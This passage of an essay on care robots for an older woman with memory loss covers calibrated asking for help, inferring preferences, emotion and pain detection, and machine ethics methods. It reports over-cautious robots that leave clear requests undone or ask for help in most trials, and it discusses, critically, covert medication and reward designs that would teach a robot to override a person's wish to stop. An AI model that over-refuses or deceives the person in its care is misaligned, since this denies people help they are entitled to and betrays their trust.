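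Derner tested CATWAY on written household instructions using three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. CATWAY's average penalty per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the models were prompted to choose between acting, asking and refusing, and 0.57 when that prompt included the penalty table. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household and new-domain tests, even after a scripted person insisted. With the plain prompt, though, the models carried out an unsafe instruction in only one of 852 decisions on the same instructions, so most of the improvement in average penalty did not come from blocking unsafe instructions. CATWAY also had the advantage of 432 labelled examples, while the prompted models had none.

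CATWAY's main drawback was excessive caution. It immediately carried out only 72 per cent of the clear household instructions, compared with 92 per cent for the plain prompt. A person living with such a robot would often have to repeat or explain a clear request.

### Robots That Ask For Help

All these rules need an estimate of how likely the robot is to be wrong, and a language model's own confidence is a poor guide. Ren and colleagues' system, KnowNo, deals with this through conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to decide how much confidence is enough. It works as follows:

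1. Researchers collect example situations, typically 400, each with a scene, a request and the person's true intention.
2. For each example, a language model writes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.
3. Someone marks the correct option, and the researchers record the score that the model gave it.
4. The researchers choose a success rate, such as 85 per cent, and set a threshold that the correct option reached in about that share of the examples. With 400 examples, the basic formula requires 341 of them. Ren and colleagues make it slightly stricter in case the examples happen to be unrepresentative.
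5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the robot has three options, with "bring the pill box" at 0.55, "bring the kettle" at 0.30 and "something else" at 0.15. The first two score above the threshold, so the robot asks whether she wants the pill box or the kettle. With a threshold of 0.35, only the pill box would remain and the robot would bring it without asking. A higher target success rate lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions.

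At 0.2, the robot has also ruled out "something else", so if the woman was only steadying herself on the counter, the robot depends on her to say so.

KnowNo works because the new request comes from the same source as the examples, so its correct option is as likely to reach the threshold as theirs were. The model's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it was biased towards options D and E whatever they contained. The system still reached its target, but it needed help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent with their main model.

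The guarantee applies to the average success rate over many requests. A robot with an 85 per cent target could get nearly every request for tea right and still be wrong about medicine much more than 15 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues criticise this type of method for ignoring what is at stake. An engineer could reduce the problem by calibrating medicine requests separately with a stricter target, but would need enough examples of them.

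The guarantee also depends on the robot describing the scene correctly, the person answering correctly and the movement succeeding. In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87 per cent of the time but completed the task 76 per cent of the time. Without help, the robot did so 51 per cent of the time. With KnowNo, it asked for help in 67 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent when using a simpler method that chose acceptable plans equally often.

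In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to someone's preferences, only some of which it knew. It completed 74 per cent of the trials, close to its 75 per cent target, but asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of them. The researchers deliberately made these tasks ambiguous, and the language model, PaLM 2, is now several generations old. Even so, the results show that a robot can meet its target by asking for help in almost every trial.

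### When the home differs from the examples

If the new requests don't resemble the calibration examples, the guarantee no longer holds. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as practical causes of such a mismatch. Rahaman (2026) says in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees "collapse".

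The loss in performance varies. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates instructions into logical formulas for robots. A version with a 95 per cent success target succeeded only 79.5 per cent of the time on unfamiliar kinds of instruction. In Derner's study, a KnowNo-style rule calibrated on household instructions did about as well as CATWAY on instructions for a factory arm, a delivery robot and a smart home. That rule only classified instructions by type, which may carry over to new settings more easily than choosing a specific plan. A robot can therefore perform well without a valid guarantee, but nobody can predict how well it will perform.

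Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples in the user's own home. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. This seems a lot to ask of an 82-year-old who may not always remember what she wanted. The calibration could also go out of date as her memory changes, even if nothing in the flat moves.

### How often current models hold back

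People often ask a robot things it can't yet know. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, showed 50 people videos of indoor spaces and collected 500 questions they might ask a robot there. About 32 per cent lacked information the robot would need. In one of the paper's examples, an elderly person asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and the robot says it is dry without having been in the bathroom.

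They then built a test with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and as many that it could answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 43 per cent of the questions it should decline, while people recognised 91 per cent. The gap was even wider for questions with unclear references, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with several, which are the category closest to "could you get that for me?" No model recognised more than 11 per cent of these, while people recognised 89 per cent.

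Yeke and colleagues found a similar weakness with instructions. They tested models on 6,069 instructions, based on 1,250 images, that a robot should hold back from following. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 39 per cent. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an earlier version of the planner in Google DeepMind's current robots, scored 16.5 per cent, which better prompting raised to 93.6 per cent.

A model that refused every request would also score 100 per cent on this measure, so the improvement doesn't show whether the prompt made the robot ask needless questions. Wu and colleagues found that prompting helped only slightly. The results may differ because the studies used different models and tasks. Yeke and colleagues also generated their instructions from fixed templates, which could make bad instructions easier to spot once the prompt has described them.

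Derner's tests from November 2026 show that newer models still give few signs of uncertainty. A common way to measure a model's uncertainty is to repeat a question and see whether the answers vary. Derner asked each model ten times what kind of instruction it had received. All ten answers were identical for 74 to 98 per cent of instructions, depending on the model and its settings. In two of the six set-ups, a rule based only on these repeated answers never led to a clear instruction being carried out.

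A robot can often reduce its uncertainty by looking again, without bothering the person. *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let models explore simulated rooms before answering questions about them. People doing the same tasks looked for views of the room that might prove them wrong, whereas the models settled on an answer early and confidently, even when their evidence was poor. The questions were about space and objects rather than requests, but a robot with the same habit might decide what "that" meant in a request without checking for objects hidden behind a kettle.

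### Too many questions

Training a robot to ask for clarification can easily make it ask too much. Wu and colleagues cite two earlier attempts, both of which produced robots that tended to do this. A fixed penalty per question doesn't capture how the questions feel to the person, since a fifth question in one evening is much more tiresome than the first.

The wording of a question matters too. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test for smart-home assistants, accepts a question only if it asks for a missing detail, such as the object, the action or the time. It rejects questions that repeat what the person has already made clear, and broad ones such as "What do you want to do?" A broad question is probably the hardest kind for someone with mild memory loss, because she has to recall her intention and put it into words again. If the robot points at each object and asks "The kettle or the pill box?", she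 only has to recognise what she wants.

Memory loss can also lead someone to make a complete request that is wrong. Taioli (2026), in a doctoral thesis on robots that cope with imperfect instructions, gives the example of someone who says "left" instead of "right" when describing a route. In simulated homes, up to three such errors in an instruction reduced the success rates of existing navigation systems by as much as 25 per cent. Taioli's method compares the instruction with what the robot has seen along the way. If the person mentioned a big clock and the robot never passed one, that part of the instruction is probably wrong, and the robot can ask about it.

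Another of Taioli's systems, which finds objects, queries its own vision-language model first and asks the person only when it needs to. The robot in the flat could similarly check whether this evening's compartment of the pill box is empty before asking the woman if she has taken her tablet. She may not remember, and being asked might upset her. An empty compartment may be better evidence than her answer, though it doesn't prove that she swallowed the tablet.

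There is little evidence here on how well people with memory loss would cope with a robot's questions. Ren and colleagues assumed the person would always help correctly, and Derner used scripted replies.

If questions distress her, the simple rule of choosing the option with the lower expected penalty can even lead the robot to act recklessly. Suppose one more question carried a penalty of 8 instead of 1. Guessing about the pills has an expected penalty of 7.4, so under the rule the robot would guess. The mistake is to consider only asking and guessing. The robot could leave the pills where they are, or reach slowly and legibly towards the kettle, so that she only has to speak if it has guessed wrong.

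## Telling what a person needs from what they choose

Suppose the robot has understood the request correctly, and the woman did want the pill box. She still refuses the tablet inside it. Her choice this evening may differ from what she would want on reflection, and both may differ from what is good for her. Four terms help to keep these apart:

- An immediate goal is what someone is trying to achieve right now. Hers is to avoid swallowing this tablet.
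- A considered preference is what she would choose with the relevant facts in mind and time to think.
- A need is something she will come to harm without, whether or not she wants it.
- Her interest is whatever would make her life go better overall. It includes her needs, but also her comfort, her pride and the kind of evening she has.

Her refusal looks the same on camera in two different cases. In the first, the tablet may be large and hard to swallow. Her goal is then to avoid choking, but on reflection she would prefer to keep treating her heart condition, and she needs the drug. Calling the pharmacist about a liquid version would serve her interest better than pressing her or dropping the subject. In the second, perhaps her doctor prescribed the tablet ten years ago for a risk that hardly matters at 82. She might then sincerely want to keep taking it without needing it.

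### Inferring values from behaviour

The standard method for inferring values from choices is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is, and the machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Inferring a goal from a moving hand is a simple case, in which the only possible rewards are for reaching one object or another.

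Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists studying consumers and computer scientists training robots independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Inverse reinforcement learning appeals to roboticists because nobody knows how to write a reward function for a task like scrambling an egg. It also works on a large scale. Google Maps researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

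Most versions assume that people choose noisily, so that they pick the better option more often but not always. For a choice between two options, this gives a short formula:

ln(chance of taking it ÷ chance of refusing it) = value of taking it − value of refusing it

Suppose the woman has taken her tablet on 4 of the last 10 evenings. Her net value for it is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, so she slightly prefers to go without. Zero would mean indifference, and someone who refused 95 per cent of the time would score about −2.9. Ten evenings are very little evidence, though a longer record would fix that. Someone who was exactly indifferent would take the tablet four times or fewer in more than a third of ten-evening periods.

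It would not fix the next one. The calculation assumes that she remembers what the tablet is for every evening. Suppose instead that she remembers on only some evenings, and on the others sees an unfamiliar pill and refuses it. The same record then supports very different conclusions:

| Evenings she remembers, out of 10 | How often she takes it when she remembers | Net value of the tablet to her |
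|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 8 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 100% | very high, with no upper limit |

Every row predicts that she takes the tablet on 4 evenings in 10. That rate also fits the opposite case, in which she doesn't want the tablet at all. She may have decided last month to stop, remember that decision on 6 evenings, and take the tablet out of habit on the other 4.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

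Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot infer what a person wants from her actions alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents her wants, plus a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes her forgetfulness and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

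When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each explanation, and found that the simplest explanations include absurd ones. In one, the woman wants nothing and behaves as she does. In another, she wants whatever she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is almost as simple. If wanting to be well and pursuing it imperfectly explains her behaviour, so does wanting to be ill and being bad at it, because reversing both her wants and her planner leaves her actions unchanged.

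The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term the researchers could define only loosely. They argued, but did not prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones. They also did not conclude that machines can't learn what people want. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. The researchers say people can do this because they share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as an error that don't come from observation alone.

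A robot therefore needs such assumptions too, and someone has to choose them. If an engineer assumes that the woman always acts on her real wishes, the robot will treat every refusal as a real wish, including those caused by forgetting. If the engineer assumes that she refuses only when she forgets, the robot will never treat a refusal as her real wish.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an informal companion to the proof, points out that two scientific theories with identical predictions are equally useful for making predictions. But a robot helper also acts on what it thinks the woman wants, so it matters which explanation of her behaviour is right. Two explanations that agree about what she will do tomorrow can disagree completely about whether to offer her the tablet.

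Some researchers simplify the problem by assuming part of the answer. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated people who had to look at an object, remember it and walk to the matching end of a maze. Their system was given the goal and the way memory fades, but had to estimate how forgetful each simulated person was. After 45 observed steps, its average error had fallen by 90 per cent. An assistant built on these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, to give moderately forgetful ones more reminders and some direct advice, and to rely more on direct advice for those who would forget a reminder at once.

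This is a sensible pattern of help, but everybody in the maze wanted to reach the right end, whereas it is unclear whether the woman wants her tablet. Zhu and colleagues also used only simulated users and acknowledge that their simple model of memory probably doesn't capture real people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that better psychology can reduce such errors, but that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of them.

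### Evidence beyond her habits

Watching a person for another year won't help if the rival explanations predict the same behavior. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that if two possible situations would produce identical records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the record will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. Asking the person or changing their circumstances can help distinguish the two situations.

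The robot could say what the tablet is for each evening before offering it. If she already knew, the reminder should change little. If she then takes it on 9 evenings in 10, forgetting becomes the better explanation. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal her reward function, up to a constant, provided the assumed model of how she chooses is correct. That condition matters here because she might simply be tired of arguing with a machine that keeps bringing up the tablet.

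The obvious step is to ask her. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a study in which people with paralysis told a system in ordinary language how fast a kitchen robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. They scored an average of 33.9 out of 35 on a cognitive scale, so the study offers little evidence about people with memory loss. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even people with good memories describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions. The robot would do better to ask her on several calm mornings than once on an evening when she is upset, and to avoid leading questions like "You do want to stay healthy, don't you?"

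A care plan lists what medicine she takes, when and why, and that may be enough to explain the refusal. But the plan can be out of date, or copied from a hospital discharge letter that nobody checked. If it still lists one tablet in the evening and her doctor moved it to the morning last week, she is right to refuse the evening tablet.

In an advance directive, a person who can still make her own decisions states what treatment she would want if she lost that capacity. Directives usually concern serious treatment, and hers may not cover an ordinary evening tablet. She may also have changed since she wrote it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes of the earlier, competent person should govern because they express her view of her whole life. Rebecca Dresser replied that carers owe more to the person as she is now, who may be content with a life her earlier self would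 have dreaded. A woman with mild memory loss may still be able to decide about the tablet herself, in which case the directive does not yet apply.

Her daughter may know that she has always hated being told what to do, or that she cries every year around the date her husband died. But relatives also report what they would want in her place, and a worried daughter may overstate how much her mother wants treatment. Clinicians know best what happens if she misses a dose, which can be dangerous or have almost no effect, depending on the drug. They know less about the rest of her life, and a doctor who sees her for ten minutes may not know that the tablet makes her too dizzy to enjoy her evenings.

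The robot can be fairly confident when these sources agree, as long as they are independent. For example, a care plan based on the daughter's account isn't further evidence for what she says.

### What counts as good for her

Even with better evidence, it would still be unclear what the robot should try to promote. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and their main theories imply different responses to the refusal.

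One theory holds that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, and most versions count considered preferences above passing ones. If she refused a tablet, a robot following this theory would remind her what it is for and then treat an informed refusal as strong evidence that she is better off without it. A familiar objection is that people lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. Someone who has been stuck indoors for years may stop wanting to go out, yet it seems wrong to conclude that going out would do her no good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as the foundation for AI systems' goals, and lists the fact that preferences change over time among the difficulties.

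Hedonists think that only good and bad feelings matter in the end. On their view, the robot should weigh her distress tonight against any pain or illness that a missed dose would cause later. This gives weight to her tears, but it could also justify crushing the tablet into her yoghurt, provided she never found out and felt better for it. Many people would think the robot had wronged her even if this worked.

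The third approach lists things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as health, friendship, knowledge and independence. Health is a reason for her to take the tablet, but independence is a reason to accept her refusal, so the robot also needs a weight for each item. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the person living with the robot may disagree with them.

Designers of robots for dementia care already make such choices. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction* (2025), the robot loses 5 points when the person is in a negative emotional state, and loses more for giving direct verbal instructions than for less intrusive help. The larger penalty for instructions puts some value on independence. The penalty for negative emotions might also teach a robot to avoid any subject that makes the person angry, including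 medicine they need.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (2025) describes a reward function for a robot that encourages people with dementia to talk about their memories. The function subtracts 200 points if the session stops early and adds 15 for using every prompt or reaching 50 rounds. If stopping early includes cases where the person has had enough, the robot would learn to treat the person's wish to stop as a very bad outcome.

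Care theorists distrust any fixed standard. *Care Norms and Carebots* (Respess, 2026) describes good care as emerging within a particular relationship, through asking, paying attention and responding. On this account, a woman's regular carer might know that she takes her tablets happily after tea but never before it, which no general theory of well-being would predict. Respess doubts that robots can take part in such relationships as people do, but a robot could still learn this routine from the carer.

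In practice, all the theories give the robot reason to find out why she refused and to stop pressing her while she is crying, at least if a short delay is medically safe. They disagree when she understands the risks and still refuses. Whether anyone may override her then is a separate question.

### Reading emotion and pain

Her tears are evidence too. A camera can probably detect them, but working out what they mean is much harder. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the common assumption that people's feelings show plainly in their faces. It concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile, anger from a scowl or sadness from a frown, according to a summary by the review's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science (*Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*).

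Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry. Scientific American's *Darwin Was Wrong* puts the figure at about 35 per cent for people in urban cultures. By either figure, a robot that looked for scowls would miss most anger. It would also detect anger that wasn't there, because people scowl when they are concentrating or have wind.

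Even actors vary in how they express the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent expressions. Sadness and anger, which seem the most likely emotions in the kitchen, were less consistent. Some feelings may have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives regret and jealousy as examples, and notes that shame shows in the body rather than the face.

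Scientific American reports that the same variation affects the voice and physiological measures, so listening to the voice doesn't solve the problem. *Remembering past emotions* also notes that researchers often use sound to measure how intense a feeling is. The robot might therefore learn from a shaking voice that the woman is upset, but not whether she is frightened, grieving or furious with it.

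Software has particular trouble reading expressions on older people's faces. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five facial-expression models on 2,052 posed photographs of 171 adults. The models were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters also did worse on the older faces, by 8.6 points, so part of the difference comes from the faces themselves. But models trained on AffectNet, a widely used collection of internet photographs, labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62 per cent of the time.

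An alarm with that error rate is nearly useless. Suppose the woman is sad or angry 10 per cent of the time and neutral otherwise, and the model catches 80 per cent of her sad or angry moments. When the model classifies her as sad or angry, the probability that it is right is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.558), or about 13 per cent. That is barely higher than the 10 per cent probability without the model, and the robot might often try to comfort her when she is neutral.

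The cause is in dispute. *Remembering past emotions* suggests that software can mistake wrinkles for expressions, and that glasses hide useful parts of the face. Wang rejects the wrinkle explanation and attributes much of the gap to how the models' final layer was trained. Retraining only that layer on older faces cut the gap to 4 points or less. That would be an easy fix, but the test used posed expressions, and a model that can name a pose may not be able to recognise a feeling.

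The evidence on pain is more encouraging, partly because the question is narrower. Kunz, Seuss and colleagues (2017) argue in *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* that carers can't rely on what people with dementia report about their own pain, and that no human observer can watch them continuously. Facial expressions do seem to help, as *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes research in which patients with dementia reacted to pain with stronger facial expressions than other people did.

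The same review describes software that Rezaei and colleagues tested on videos of older people during potentially painful physiotherapy. It scored 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.86 means that, given one video frame with pain and one without, the software would rate the painful one higher about 86 per cent of the time. The researchers used coded facial movements to decide which frames showed pain, so the test measured how well the software recognised a pained face, and someone who hurt without showing it would count as free of pain.

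PainChek, a phone-based tool already in use, combines automatic face analysis with other observations. In *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2022) studied assessments of 3,144 people with dementia, whose average age was 83. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* found good reliability and validity among hospital patients with dementia. People carried out the assessments in both studies, so the results don't show how well a robot would do alone in a dim kitchen.

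According to the hospital study, badly managed pain can lead people with dementia to reject care. The woman may be refusing the tablet because something hurts, and if the tablet is a painkiller, her refusal could be a sign that she needs it. The robot should consider whether she is in pain before attributing her refusal to stubbornness or forgetfulness.

Dementia can also mislead observers in the other direction. *Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly* cites a study in which people with dementia showed fewer positive facial expressions at moments meant to evoke feeling. A robot that judged its success by her smiles might conclude that she dislikes the music she loves. It would do better to learn how she shows her feelings from people who know her, and to ask "Does something hurt?" instead of telling her she looks sad.

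### More than one person in the home

Suppose the woman's brother comes to stay for a month. She likes the radio on in the evening, but he likes quiet. When the robot asks each of them privately, she chooses the radio 60 per cent of the time and he chooses silence 95 per cent of the time. By the formula, her preference for the radio is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and his preference for silence is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A robot that added the two would turn the radio off, because his preference is larger.

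This is unfair to her, because the formula measures each preference relative to that person's own inconsistency. In Rawat and Rust's full version, the logarithm is multiplied by a measure of how noisy the person's choices are. If hers are eight times as noisy as his, perhaps because she loses track of the question, her preference comes to about 3.2 on his scale and the radio should stay on. The robot can't work out the right multiplier from their answers alone. If it ignores the problem, it will tend to favour whoever answers most consistently and keep deciding against the person with memory loss.

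The robot could use only each person's ranking of the options, without comparing how strongly people prefer them. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Two of these conditions are that no single person always gets their way and that the group's choice between two options doesn't depend on how people rank a third. Taking turns would probably work better for sharing a radio.

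A tablet is different, because she is the one who swallows it. Her brother's dislike of arguments at bedtime shouldn't count for much against her wishes or her health. Other decisions are harder to assign to one person. Her daughter may want a message about every refused dose, and she has a stake in this because she gets the phone call if her mother collapses. But the messages would also let the daughter monitor her mother's evenings. If the daughter bought the robot and set it up, its settings may favour her without anyone deciding they should.

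Relatives can therefore report what the woman wants while also having wants of their own. When the daughter says "Mum would want me to know", the robot can't tell from that sentence whether she is reporting her mother's wish or expressing her own. It could ask the woman herself on a good morning, with her daughter out of the room, and ask again every few months in case her answer changes.

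## Choosing an action: duties, predicted consequences and written rules

A robot that understands why the woman refused her tablet still has to decide what to do, and every option harms her health, her privacy or her control over her evening.

Roboticists have tried several ways for a robot to choose an action: weighing duties, simulating what would happen next, checking its plans against a list of prohibitions, and following rules written in ordinary language. Some philosophers think engineers shouldn't build any of these systems.

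### Whether a robot should make moral decisions at all

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) rejected at least six reasons that supporters had given for building artificial moral agents. They use the term to mean robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety, without a person's input at the time.

One of the six reasons was that robots will inevitably work in places like hospitals, where moral questions come up constantly. The two philosophers replied that a robot can work in such a place without being given moral decisions to make. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator of a possible heart attack and lets them decide what to do.

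Engineers already use sensors, guards and limits on where people use a robot to prevent it from hurting anyone, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins also rejected safety as a reason for giving robots moral reasoning. They objected to the word "moral" because it encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning, but wanted academic research to continue.

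In 2021, Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, replied that safety is enough for a toaster but not for every machine. They described three situations in which a robot needs more:

- doing nothing would allow harm, as when someone has fallen into a river
- the robot has to choose between the safety of two people
- safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine

A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure the patient always takes the medicine. Formosa and Ryan added that a robot should make such decisions only if handing them to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

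The two sides also disagree about an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the example shows how hard it is to tell a good robot from a bad one. Formosa and Ryan think the robot should usually fetch the wine, as a relative would, because people don't normally override each other's choices to get the best health outcome. The question should be answered even though it is difficult, because the robot will either bring the wine or not.

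In the flat, the robot could often leave the decision about the tablet to a person, for example by ringing the daughter at eight in the evening. With many drugs, she would have time to think. But the call would reveal a refusal that her mother may have wanted to keep private, so a robot that always rings is following a moral policy, whatever its designers call it. It also can't ring someone to ask how long to keep hold of a cup. A home helper therefore needs a way to weigh safety against other values. The objection to the word "moral" is stronger, because a company could easily use it to make a machine sound kinder than it is.

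Robbins later proposed envelopment, which means keeping an AI system within known limits, as a dishwasher does by washing dishes inside a box. A home robot can't work inside a box, but its makers can rule out some tasks, as 1X did when it blocked NEO from cooking. A robot that never handled medicine would avoid much of the problem with the tablet, but it would be less useful to someone who forgets to take her tablets.

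Formosa and Ryan accept that people may get worse at making moral decisions if they leave them to machines, and they advise particular caution in care work. If the robot deals with every refusal, the daughter gets little practice at persuading her mother or giving way to her.

### Weighing duties

Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind people to take their medicine. In their 2010 Scientific American article, *Robot Be Good*, they describe it as the first robot, to their knowledge, to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. Nao can walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk about it and email an overseer, typically a doctor.

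The robot has three duties: to help the patient benefit from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons treat them as prima facie duties, meaning each holds unless another outweighs it. Someone may break a trivial promise, for example, to prevent serious harm.

A list of duties doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons note that people disagree about this and tend to favour whichever duty suits them. The Andersons therefore used an approach inspired by the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two are consistent.

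Ethicists first decide what would be right in a set of cases, and a learning program then looks for a general principle that agrees with them. The following cases are invented, with harm and lost benefit on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Refused treatment | Harm if the robot accepts the refusal | Benefit lost | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that prevents strokes | 2 | 1 | Challenge |
| Exercises that would let her walk again | 0 | 2 | Challenge |
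| Vitamin | 0 | 1 | Accept |

One rule that fits all three verdicts is to challenge the patient if accepting her refusal would cause at least 1 point of harm or lose 2 points of benefit. A rule that requires 2 points of harm fits just as well, because none of the cases involves exactly 1 point. The ethicists would have to judge another case to choose between the rules.

The Andersons' program learned a principle close to the first rule. Under this principle, a robot should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would allow harm or severely reduce the patient's welfare.

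The learning happens before anyone uses the robot. For each medicine, the overseer then enters when the patient should take it, the most harm that missing a dose could do and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot uses these figures to work out how well it is meeting each duty as time passes.

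Suppose the woman refuses a heart tablet at 8 pm, and her doctor has entered a maximum harm of 2 points after four hours. If the harm builds up evenly, it grows by half a point an hour. Suppose also that half a point justifies a reminder and a full point justifies an email to the doctor, which is more intrusive. The robot would remind her at 9 pm and email the doctor at 10 pm. If the doctor had entered eight hours, the robot would remind her at 10 pm and send the email at midnight. If she refused a vitamin with 1 point of benefit and no possible harm from missing it, the robot would do neither.

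The calculation is easy to follow, but most of the moral judgement is made when the doctor sets the numbers. It also leaves out her crying. The Andersons imagined a more advanced robot, EthEl, that would count ignoring a resident's distress as a failure to prevent harm. If another reminder would add 1 point of distress and waiting would add only half a point of medical harm, the robot should wait.

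According to AZoRobotics, Nao backs off if missing a dose carries little risk, as with a painkiller. That would be a mistake if the woman were refusing the drug because she was in pain.

The Andersons also assumed that the patient was a competent adult. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, meaning more decline than normal ageing explains. Nao has no input that indicates how far such a patient's refusal reflects their considered wishes.

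The Andersons later made the method more general. *GenEth* describes a program that develops principles for any field through a dialogue with ethicists. They checked these principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the program's judgements with those of ethicists. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to a simulated and a real eldercare robot. They expected ethicists to agree on enough cases, because they thought people were more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

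That is plausible for vitamins. The Andersons themselves thought machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions at all in situations where most ethicists would not agree, and a refusal by someone with mild memory loss may well be one of those situations.

### Simulating what happens next

The roboticist Alan Winfield built a robot that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. It uses an internal simulator, which he calls a consequence engine, to test what would happen to itself and those around it after each possible next action. It then picks the action that leads to the least harm. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield explains that consequences are convenient because a robot can estimate them. He found it much harder to imagine how to build a robot around duties or virtues.

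In the experiments, other small robots stood in for people. When one proxy headed for a hole, the ethical robot drove into its path to turn it away, and this worked well. When two headed for the hole at once, the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 trials because it kept recalculating and changing direction until it was too late to reach either. It would probably have saved more proxies by choosing one at random and sticking with it.

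Formosa and Ryan discuss the criticism that the robot in these experiments needed to be more capable, and that making it more ethical wouldn't have helped. A faster robot would presumably have saved both proxies more often. But the way the robot made decisions was part of the problem, and in some emergencies even a very capable robot can't save everyone.

The same method could help with the kettle, which has just boiled. In this invented example, a scald counts as 50 points of harm, and the robot also subtracts something from the woman's independence when it interferes:

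| Action | Chance of a scald | Expected harm | Cost to independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tell her the kettle is hot | 4% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Move the kettle out of reach | 1% | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The robot should tell her that the kettle is hot. But if the engineer leaves out independence, moving the kettle has the lowest score, so the robot would always take it away from her. Winfield's robot had this limitation because it followed rules for minimising harm. He consulted the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who said that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration. She distinguished this from the stronger claim that it could choose the right action overall.

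Simulation works best when the outcome depends on simple physics. A robot can predict quite well whether a wheeled machine will roll into a hole, but predicting whether a crying woman will calm down if the robot comes closer is much harder. A score based on a poor prediction is unreliable, even if it is precise.

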